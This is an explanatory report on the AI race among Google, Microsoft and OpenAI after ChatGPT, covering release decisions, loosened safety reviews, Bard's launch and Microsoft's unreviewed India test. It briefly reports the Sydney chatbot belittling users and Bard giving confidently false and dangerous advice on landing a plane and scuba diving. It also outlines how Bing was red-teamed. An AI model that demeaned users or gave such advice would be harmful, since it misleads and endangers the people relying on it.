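# The race between Google, Microsoft and OpenAI after ChatGPT

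## Google, Microsoft and OpenAI before ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, a San Francisco company whose biggest investor was Microsoft, released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that answers questions and writes text. Google had kept its own chatbots from general release for years, but on 6 February 2023 it announced a rival named Bard. The next day Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in mid-March, and Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

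All these products run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the program predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a procedure then adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct token slightly more likely. After a vast number of these adjustments, the program can write by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. To turn a language model into a chatbot, a program that people converse with, engineers usually train it further on examples of good replies, then give it the conversation so far and have it generate the next reply. The prediction task does not reward truth as such, so a model can produce a fluent recommendation for a restaurant that does not exist. Much of the argument over releasing chatbots was about this weakness.

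### What a race to the bottom is

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers a standard because the others do or may, though all would prefer that everyone kept it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explained how this could happen to AI safety.

A game with two companies shows the mechanism. Each is about to release a chatbot and can either test it carefully or rush it out. The numbers stand for how good the outcome is for a company, counting money, reputation and whatever else its people care about.

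| What the company does | What its rival does | Payoff in the first game | Payoff in the second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care | Takes care | 3 | 3 |
| Rushes | Takes care | 4 | 2.5 |
| Takes care | Rushes | 1 | 1 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 2 | 2 |

In the first game, a company with a careful rival gets 4 points by rushing and 3 by taking care. If the rival rushes, the company gets 2 by rushing and 1 by taking care. Rushing earns one more point either way, so a company does better by rushing even if it completely trusts its rival to take care. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both rush and get 2 each, though both would have got 3 by taking care. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

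The second game changes one number. Suppose that fines, lawsuits or angry customers cut the reward for rushing past a careful rival from 4 to 2.5. If both companies are careful, neither has a reason to change, since rushing would lower its reward from 3 to 2.5. If both are rushing, neither has a reason to slow down first, since its reward would drop from 2 to 1. A company's best choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that it thinks its rival will take care. Taking care yields 3*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and rushing yields 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so taking care is better when *p* is above two thirds. In this game, known as an assurance game or Stag Hunt, a company rushes only because it fears that the other will.

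Companies stuck in the first game need somebody to change the payoffs, while in the second a believable promise may be enough. Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and market pressure explain why drug makers, who also gain from being early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They acknowledge that their model leaves out a lot. Care comes in degrees, a company can cut corners unintentionally, and the analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, which some markets do not offer. Not every contest of this shape is bad for the public. Customers benefit from a price war, for example, even though it hurts sellers.

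People also use "race to the bottom" as an insult for any fast competition, so it helps to decide in advance what would justify the term. Its definition implies three tests.

1. A company's standard fell below its own earlier practice. A company that was careless all along has not lowered anything.
2. A rival's move caused the fall. Standards also slip because managers want to save money, or because they come to think the risk smaller than they had supposed.
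3. All the companies would have preferred that everyone kept the standard. If one of them thought the old standard too strict and would have dropped it without any competitor in sight, the companies were disagreeing about risk.

The last is the hardest to check because it depends on what executives would have wanted in a situation that never arose. Checking the first requires a baseline, and Google left a fairly detailed one.

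### Google's unreleased chatbots

Before ChatGPT, people in the field broadly regarded Google as the world leader in AI research (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern large language models, and built BERT, which was the best language model available for several years. Since 2014, Google had also owned DeepMind, the London lab whose program beat the world champion at Go.

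Google also had a good chatbot early. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. Paid workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the other person had just written. The second criterion was meant to catch bots that answer everything with "I don't know", which often makes sense but isn't specific. Averaged over the two criteria, Meena scored 79%, people scored 86%, and the existing chatbots that the team tested scored at least 23 points lower than Meena.

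Neither question measures whether a reply is true or harmless, and Google withheld Meena from the public for those reasons. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in the announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, that Google was not releasing a public demonstration because of the challenges of safety and bias, though it might share the model with researchers in the coming months.

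*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal article from March 2023 republished by Fox Business, explains why Google did not release its Meena chatbot. Google had adopted seven AI principles in 2018, after its employees revolted against a military drone project, and one of them required that AI tools be "built and tested for safety". The Meena team asked for at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given its GPT-2 model. Google's leadership refused, saying the chatbot did not meet the principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020. Some employees also had in mind Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. A New York Times investigation from April 2023, republished by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose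 speed over caution*, also reports that Google had judged Meena too risky to release, citing three people with knowledge of the process.

The team then built a much larger successor, LaMDA, with up to 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena, and trained it on 1.56 trillion words (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). This time they measured safety and what they called groundedness: of the replies that make claims about the world, the share that an authoritative source supports. Making the model bigger improved its conversation but left it far behind people on both measures. Further training on examples labelled by workers, together with access to a search tool, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. These measurements, made by the people who built the system, supported Google's stated reason for holding back.

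Daniel De Freitas, who had started Meena as a side project, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, pressed Google to give outside researchers access to its chatbot, to add it to the Google Assistant, and then to demonstrate it publicly. In May 2021, Google showed the public only two prerecorded conversations, in which LaMDA answered as Pluto and as a paper airplane. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked the pair to stay but would not promise a release, and in late 2021 they left to found the chatbot company Character. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, Google considered releasing a version of it in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his conclusions began causing controversy inside the company. Google, which later fired Lemoine for publishing conversations with LaMDA, says that his concerns had no merit.

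Google was cautious about products, but it did not welcome critics. In late 2020 it blocked Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, its leading AI ethics researchers, from publishing a paper which warned that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory language. Both were soon forced out. Gebru said Google fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining about it to colleagues. Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. It accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by copying work emails to a personal account.

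Current and former employees told the Journal, in an article carried by Fox Business, that managers worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising as well as safety. Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion that Google's parent company took in during 2022. A chatbot that invents facts threatens both users and the advertising business, so we cannot tell from the decision to hold it back which worry weighed more. Pichai said in 2025, as Goldman reported, that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", and that in 2022 it still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. By his account, the company had never ruled out chatbots and was waiting for the product to be good enough, though an executive who has to answer for the delay could be expected to explain it that way.

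### Microsoft's bet on OpenAI

Microsoft's executives knew the company was behind, but they had not always thought OpenAI was the answer. In early 2018 they were close to walking away from OpenAI, GeekWire found after reviewing more than 200 documents from a lawsuit against both companies by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning merely a supply of chips. Microsoft's head of AI research had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough.

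Scott had changed his mind by 12 June 2019, when he emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, the co-founder. In the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he said he had been wrong to dismiss the leading AI labs while they competed at "game-playing stunts". When he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models, he became "very, very worried". He gave the example of BERT, which Microsoft took about six months to copy, even with Google's design to work from, because its computing infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had BERT for at least six months by then, so it gained a year to put the model into products and move on to bigger ones. Scott could already see the results. Google Search had jumped ten percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked, and Gmail's auto-complete was "getting scarily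 good". He thought Microsoft was multiple years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella replied, copying in the chief financial officer, that this was why he wanted "to do this".

The following month Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, in return for exclusive rights to supply its cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology. Gates had wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Scott's email became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google, as Confino (2024) reported in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*. Much of it is still blacked out, but it is unusually good evidence of motive because Scott wrote it to colleagues before the deal. Fear of Google's lead was already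 driving Microsoft more than three years before ChatGPT's release.

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft later outgrew it. Musk's lawyer presented the email in court in May 2026, while Nadella was testifying. According to GeekWire's report of the testimony, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door". He said Microsoft could not afford one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had less computing power while it took on "a massive dependency". That dependency meant Microsoft needed to get OpenAI's technology into its own products soon.

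Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified that the goal people inside the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She also testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her the goal mattered for continued funding from Microsoft.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI made ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early in 2022. OpenAI (2022) describes the method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in its launch post. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations for the model to imitate, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second program, called a reward model, to score replies. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to earn higher scores.

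In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and would sometimes obey harmful instructions or show bias. Google had measured much the same weaknesses in LaMDA, and its managers had treated safety as a condition of release. OpenAI released ChatGPT despite these faults, as a free "research preview" to gather feedback from users. It regarded release as one of the ways to learn about safety, and described its approach as "iterative deployment", in which each release provides lessons for the safety of the next, more capable system.

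OpenAI's staff had spent 2022 preparing GPT-4, which they planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November, executives told them to release a chatbot within two weeks using an older model, and ChatGPT was public thirteen days later. Some executives worried that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and they thought feedback on an old model would improve the new one, according to a February 2023 New York Times article that Khaleej Times republished as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*.

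OpenAI's own post confirms that it wanted feedback. The claim that it feared rivals comes from people whom the Times did not name, and OpenAI declined to comment. Altman said in a court filing that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a preview of existing technology. The two accounts are compatible, since the team was reviving a chatbot it already had. The revenue target looks like a weaker explanation for the date, because OpenAI gave the product away and expected little of it. According to a November 2023 news report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), staff bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Mark Chen, later OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on the OpenAI podcast in 2025 that there was "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch at all.

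Few people seem to have been involved in that decision. Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch, according to the report that Willison quoted. Two OpenAI board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, according to court documents cited by GeekWire. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, but she thought it showed that the company's procedures for important decisions were inadequate.

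ChatGPT passed one million users within five days. Later in December Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced two million on Twitter, and Altman asked him to delete the message because he thought it unwise to boast of such growth. At the beginning of February 2023 the Times reported more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. The better-known figure is 100 million users within two months. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, distrusted it because it came from SimilarWeb, which estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions, and he thought the 30 million more reliable. In late January Altman texted Nadella that ChatGPT had six million daily users, the most OpenAI's computers could handle, and that it had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. That message, private at the time, lends some support to the Times's lower count of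 daily visits. Nadella had been asking when OpenAI would start to charge, and on 1 February it did, at $20 a month.

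## Google's "code red" and the release of Bard

At a company-wide meeting in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur, which drew on CNBC's reporting. Dean agreed that chatbots met a need people seemed to have, but said they "can make stuff up". According to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023*, he joked that one might tell you elephants lay the largest eggs.

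At that point the public could try LaMDA only through AI Test Kitchen, an app with three narrow demonstrations. Dean said Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products". Pichai told staff that Google had to be "bold and responsible" and that 2023 would be a "point of inflection" for conversational AI. Neither man said when Google would release more of its technology, or how reliable it would have to be first.

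### What the "code red" was

By 21 December, the New York Times had reported that Google's leadership had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) reports that one executive told the Times the response to such chatbots was make or break for Google. The Times also reported that Pichai had upended the work of several groups and moved people from research, trust and safety, and other departments onto new AI products ahead of a conference in May.

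Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the Advanced Technology Review Council, a powerful group that included research and safety executives, that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI and that they should fast-track AI projects. This account comes from Jen Gennai, who attended the meeting and described it to her staff in the Responsible Innovation group, which she ran and which checked products against Google's AI principles. She said some of the executives had answered that they would maintain their safety standards. The Times reviewed a recording of her remarks for its April 2023 investigation, which Communications Today republished. Her description is better evidence than most of what we have about these months because she gave it to colleagues at the time and not to a reporter afterwards.

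In late January CNBC obtained an internal memo with instructions for one of Google's AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". Google would not confirm that a public chatbot was coming. Fortune (2023) quoted a spokesperson, Lily Lin, as saying the company was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

In March 2023, after Bard had opened to the public, Pichai told the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, "I did not issue a code red," though he said other people had probably sent emails saying there was one. He confirmed that he was urging teams to move quickly on large language models, according to Search Engine Journal's summary of the interview, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search*. He also said that Google had known how capable OpenAI's team was, but that the public's response to ChatGPT had surprised him.

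Pichai's denial is largely compatible with the Times report, which attributed the declaration to Google's leadership, a term that could mean any number of senior people. He rejected the claim in later articles, including Goldman's, that he had personally declared a code red. In both accounts, ChatGPT's reception caught Google by surprise, Pichai then pressed his teams to hurry, and people inside Google probably called this a code red. The accounts differ only on whether he used the words himself.

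### Faster reviews and more risk

Google also changed how it reviewed AI products. In January 2023 the Times described a slide presentation that laid out a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects more quickly. Google would look for ways to let development teams conduct their own reviews, and it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

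The word "recalibrate" suggests that Google meant to loosen its standards, although a faster review could be just as strict if it only cut time spent waiting for a meeting. In the slides, Google made accuracy and safety priorities for a planned search chatbot. It set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output without aiming to prevent it altogether.

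That December, Gennai, who was in charge of the reviews, told her group to expect a lower pass mark because of the pace of releases. Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. Child safety would still require 100%, she said, but a product might not need 99% on fairness, Google's term for avoiding bias, and 80 or 85% might be enough. She was speaking loosely, and such scores mean little without details of the tests.

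A Bloomberg investigation made her remarks public in April 2023. Its reporters had interviewed 18 current and former employees and read internal documents. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them "experiments". Staff responsible for ethics also said they had been told "not to get in the way", according to 9to5Google's summary of the investigation, *Googlers say Bard AI is ‘useless’*.

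A former employee later gave Fox Business' *Former Google employee* a similar account of the launch of Gemini, Bard's successor. The former employee said that product teams could refuse reviewers' requests to run tests because the two groups reported to different managers, and that promotion depended on launching products. This is one anonymous account of a later release, so it doesn't show how Google handled Bard, but it suggests why a request to hurry might have met little resistance.

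### The announcement of Bard

In December 2022, Google vice president Sissie Hsiao took charge of building the ChatGPT rival, with a hundred days to do it. WIRED reconstructed the work in 2025 from interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Hsiao told the magazine that the company had asked for "quality over speed, but fast". Early versions of the chatbot fell back on crude stereotypes. When asked for biographies, it would describe a person with an Indian name as a Bollywood actor and a man with a Chinese name as a computer scientist. Such failures fall under what Google calls fairness, a category in which Gennai had said a lower score might be acceptable.

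On 6 February Pichai announced Bard and said that "trusted testers" outside the company would try it before a wider release "in the coming weeks". In the announcement, *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023), he explained that Google would start with a much smaller version of LaMDA. It needed less computing power, so more people could use it and Google would get more feedback. Google would combine that feedback with its own tests to make sure Bard's answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness". Groundedness was the measure on which LaMDA had fallen well short of people. The timing is awkward for Google because Pichai gave the public a rough release date before the outside testers had reported anything.

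Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had suggested using Bard to explain the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old. In an advertisement, Bard answered a similar question by wrongly saying that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken one in 2004. News of the mistake spread on 8 February, the day of Google's Paris event on search and AI and the day after Microsoft presented its new Bing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. The error may not explain the whole fall, since investors were also comparing Google's presentation with Microsoft's.

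Hsiao later called it "an innocent mistake", Quartz reported. It was the kind of mistake Dean had described in December, a confident but false answer, and it hurt Google's reputation as he had feared. Employees blamed haste, calling the announcement "rushed", "botched" and "un-Googley" in internal messages that CNBC obtained. Several criticised Pichai for raising expectations that their colleagues in Paris could not meet, according to gHacks' *Google employees criticize Bard's botched announcement*. A Google employee working on AI told Fortune (2023) that the company had brought project timelines forward and was "trying to respond super quickly".

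### Internal objections

Google then asked its employees to test Bard, and about 80,000 people took part, according to WIRED. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another asked how to land a plane and got instructions that would have led to a crash, and a third received scuba advice that they thought could seriously injure or kill a diver. In February an employee posted a message titled "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", which cur.at quotes from Bloomberg's investigation. Nearly 7,000 colleagues saw it, and many agreed. Employees told Bloomberg that Google mostly ignored such feedback to launch sooner.

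People who test a chatbot look for its worst answers and share the worst they find, so we can't use these messages to estimate how often Bard failed. We also can't infer how many people agreed with a post from how many saw it. A former employee told WIRED that Bard's bad answers were dumb but not dangerous. Other staff thought Bard was safer than its rivals, and some welcomed the pressure to finally release something.

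At an all-hands meeting on 2 March, employees questioned Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, about the company's plans. Mollman (2023) described staff who had found the February demonstration "demoralizing". They were told that Bard was not search and that people should think of it as a companion for ideas. This was a sensible description of a program that invents facts, but it also lowered the accuracy people would expect from it.

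The most serious dispute concerns the formal review. In March, two members of Gennai's team assessed Bard's risks and recommended against releasing it. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the risks.

Gennai rejected much of this. She told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg, which reported that she had overruled the reviewers, that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who chose a limited launch with guardrails and disclaimers. Google told the Times that it had limited the launch because of these internal debates.

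Gennai's replies conflict with the accusation that the final document made Bard look safer than the reviewers believed it was, and only the two versions of the document could settle the matter. The removal of the recommendation is less disputed, since Gennai did not deny it and explained why she thought the recommendation did not belong there. Google had therefore used the word "experiment" both to prepare the public for mistakes and as a reason to stop its reviewers from advising against a launch.

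Senior leaders had also made the decision about Meena in 2020, so the reviewers had not lost a veto. This time, the leaders offered a limited release, which they had refused the Meena team, as a compromise to people who wanted no release.

### The launch of 21 March

Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain through a waiting list. Axios' *Google begins public testing of Bard chatbot* (2023) linked the hurry to a desire, common across the industry, to look like a leader and to get user feedback it needed. Fortune (2023) described Google as "treading carefully" because, with its search business at stake, it had more to lose than its competitors.

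As precautions, Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep Bard on topic, offered alternative drafts of each answer, and added a "Google it" button so that people could check what they had read. Six weeks after Google had accidentally published an error, Hsiao and Collins (2023) warned in *Try Bard and share your feedback* that Bard could present false information confidently. As an example, they included Bard's answer to a question about easy houseplants, which gave the wrong scientific name for the ZZ plant.

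The page where people typed their questions carried a notice that Bard "may display inaccurate or offensive information that doesn't represent Google's views". iiab.live's *Bard (chatbot)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article from May 2023, adds that employees had begun testing a larger version, "Big Bard", in mid-March. Pichai said on Hard Fork that Google was deliberately keeping Bard away from its most capable models for the time being. In February he had said that Google chose the small model because it needed less computing power. Safety and computing power may both have been reasons, but the saving in computing power makes the choice look less like a sacrifice for safety.

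On launch day, Pichai warned that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). Users soon got Bard to call Google a monopoly and ask the government to break it up. The public's response was otherwise muted.

The launch was a real change for Google. The company had withheld Meena because of concerns about safety and bias, but it released Bard while acknowledging both problems. Because its staff had argued about the risks, Google still used a waiting list, capped conversations and warnings, all of which reduced the harm a bad answer could do. The memo about "a response to ChatGPT" is clear evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the change, but how much it contributed is harder to establish.

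### Would Google have launched anyway?

Pichai complicated this in October 2025, when he said at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference that Google would probably have launched a chatbot within months anyway. Salesforce's *Dreamforce 2025 Live Blog* (2025) gives the October date, while Goldman places his appearance in September. In a fuller version of his remarks in NDTV, he said there was "a lot of risk" in releasing the chatbot in 2022. He also said that ChatGPT had excited him, "because I knew the window had shifted".

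Bard came out roughly "a few months" after November 2022, so Pichai's statement, taken literally, means that competition hardly changed the date. His estimate can't be checked, but Dean's remark about getting the technology into real products gives it some support, as does Pichai's promise at the December meeting that 2023 would be a turning point. However, if Google had already been on course for a spring launch, it would have had little reason to reassign its staff, set a hundred-day deadline and rewrite its review process.

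The comment about the window is more informative. Google had feared that people would not accept a faulty chatbot from a company they trusted for facts. After ChatGPT, millions of people were using a faulty chatbot and enjoying it. If Pichai believed that this made the public more forgiving, then OpenAI had made releasing Bard less risky for Google and waiting more risky. Google could then reasonably take more risk with its reputation, but anyone who followed Bard's advice on scuba diving faced the same danger as before.

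### OpenAI's own "code red"

Three years later, OpenAI was responding to Google. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, the latest version of the model that had replaced Bard's, to wide praise. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT in a memo to employees, which The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported. Axios' *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals* (2025) attributed the alarm to Google's growing strength.

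ChatGPT was still well ahead, with more than 800 million weekly users. The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, and a monthly count is more generous because it includes people who visit only once or twice a month. But Gemini was growing quickly, up from 450 million in July. A person briefed on OpenAI's thinking told Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) that Altman compared competitive threats to a pandemic that a company has to fight early (*Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*).

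The memo redirected employees to work on ChatGPT and its underlying models. Two of the priorities, according to a report by The Information cited by the trade site Salesforce Ben, were letting each user customise how the chatbot behaves and improving the model's behaviour so that people would prefer it to rivals. To make room, OpenAI postponed advertising, an expanded shopping service and, to a lesser extent, its work on agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). The company had been counting on these for revenue. The code red was to last eight weeks and end with a second big product update in late January.

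OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in mid-December. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said that the model had been in the works for months and that the code red had not directly determined its timing, though the extra resources had helped. She described a code red as a way to show the company what to put first and what could wait. OpenAI had already declared others over the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, so by then a code red was a fairly ordinary management exercise. Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI delayed products and changed its priorities, but they do not mention looser reviews like those that accompanied Google's alarm in 2022.

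## Microsoft's new Bing and the release of GPT-4

Microsoft was working on a chatbot for Bing well before ChatGPT came out. Around May 2022, ethicists and other employees warned in several documents that the chatbot's technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. That summer Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, tried an early version of OpenAI's next model. He asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then write the result in English characters, and was delighted with the answer. Nadella decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it, according to an April 2023 New York Times investigation republished by Communications Today.

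Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, led by Natasha Crampton, had written rules for this kind of work, but five current and former employees told the Times that the company did not enforce them consistently. Transparency was one of Microsoft's principles, yet three people involved said that ethics experts working on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had used to train its systems. Crampton replied that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing and that "key people" had access to the training data. Both accounts could be true if the ethics experts were not among those people.

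In October 2022 Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. The team had been one of the company's largest technology ethics teams, and had trained and advised the people who designed products. The few remaining members joined daily meetings with the Bing team as it hurried towards a launch.

OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, so it cannot have caused any of these decisions. Rivalry with Google might have caused some of them, because Microsoft's executives had worried about Google's lead since at least 2019.

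### The India test and the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's launch, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Sydney was Microsoft's internal name for the Bing chatbot. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) points out that the user had sworn at the chatbot and threatened to expose it, so the exchange was hardly a fair sample of its behaviour. Still, the chatbot told one tester that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another wrote that Microsoft should remove it or fix it completely. A customer service representative on the forum asked whether the question was about Bing.

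Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote in February 2023 that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The representative's confusion makes it believable that this was an honest oversight, but it also means Microsoft was running a public test without reliably reading the results.

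Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, that was supposed to review powerful models before release. In a policy statement prepared for a British government summit, Microsoft (2023) said that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review. Their teams then documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced a model's risks, including by having people try to make it misbehave. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the product that would use the model. The company said that GPT-4 had been through the joint process.

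The statement left out the India test. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the New York Times that some colleagues believed Microsoft had used an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022. He had heard that Microsoft did this without the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

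Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the India tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he confirmed that Bing had run "a small flight", a trial on a limited number of users, which mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. Roose (2024) reported in an updated version of the article that Shaw also confirmed the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand and said that approval came later. Shaw had said that a "predecessor" of the board approved the early 2023 release, which appears to conflict with Microsoft's claim that the board's processes dated from 2021.

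We still don't know which model produced the rude replies in November, because Microsoft was also testing older models in India and Shaw did not say which users had seen the new one.

OpenAI's directors heard about the test by accident. Tasha McCauley was leaving a board meeting when an employee took her aside and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefings, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that "it just was kind of completely ignored".

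Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for more advanced AI until 2024, brought up the incident when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). NeuronFeed reports that she thought the model itself posed little risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Helen Toner, a former director, said in her deposition that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The trial also brought attention to a separate dispute inside OpenAI over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, needed the board's approval.

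Campbell's view seems right. A small trial of a rude chatbot probably did little damage, but Microsoft clearly fell below its own standard by running it without the review it had agreed to. This happened before ChatGPT was released, so Microsoft was not yet competing with it.

### The January investment

In January 2023, with ChatGPT drawing millions of users, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, bringing its total commitment to about $13 billion. In a memo to the board that month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion, roughly seven times the investment. Under a footnote in the memo, that figure would grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella about the memo in court in May 2026, Nadella confirmed the numbers but said the return could just as easily have been zero, GeekWire reported.

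The deal had been in preparation since the previous April, so ChatGPT did not prompt it. The deal gave Microsoft a large financial interest in getting people to use OpenAI's models, and Microsoft began adding the technology to its products, including Bing, as Fortune (2023) noted.

### The launch of the new Bing

On 7 February, Nadella and Altman presented the new Bing at Microsoft's headquarters. Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, said that search engines failed to give good answers to half of the 10 billion queries people typed, according to Axios' *How Bing's AI reboot could shake up the search business* (2023). Microsoft hoped a chatbot could answer those queries.

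Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that when a user typed a question, Bing searched the web and gave the language model the question, the recent conversation, the top search results, and standing instructions called a metaprompt. The model then wrote a reply with links to its sources. The search results were meant to keep the answers accurate, but Microsoft warned that the model could still add claims that none of its sources contained, especially about calculations, prices and dates.

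Microsoft tested extensively before the launch. In late summer 2022 it began working with OpenAI to provoke harmful answers from GPT-4 without safeguards, and a mixed team of experts later attacked Bing itself. To test at a larger scale, Microsoft used a program to simulate a user in conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the harmful replies, following guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely matched people's. Microsoft also filtered questions and answers, required users to sign in, and admitted them gradually from a waiting list.

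Mehdi offered another reason for giving the public access. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," he told Axios, as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had defended the release of ChatGPT in much the same way. The argument is reasonable for a limited release if the company listens to its testers, but Microsoft had not done so in India.

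### "We made them dance"

A few hours after the presentation, Nadella gave an interview to Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge. Patel asked whether attacking Google's most important product would spoil the friendlier relations between the two companies. Nadella praised Google and Pichai, then called Google "the 800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped Microsoft's innovation would bring it onto the dance floor. He added that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", a remark that *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) also reports.

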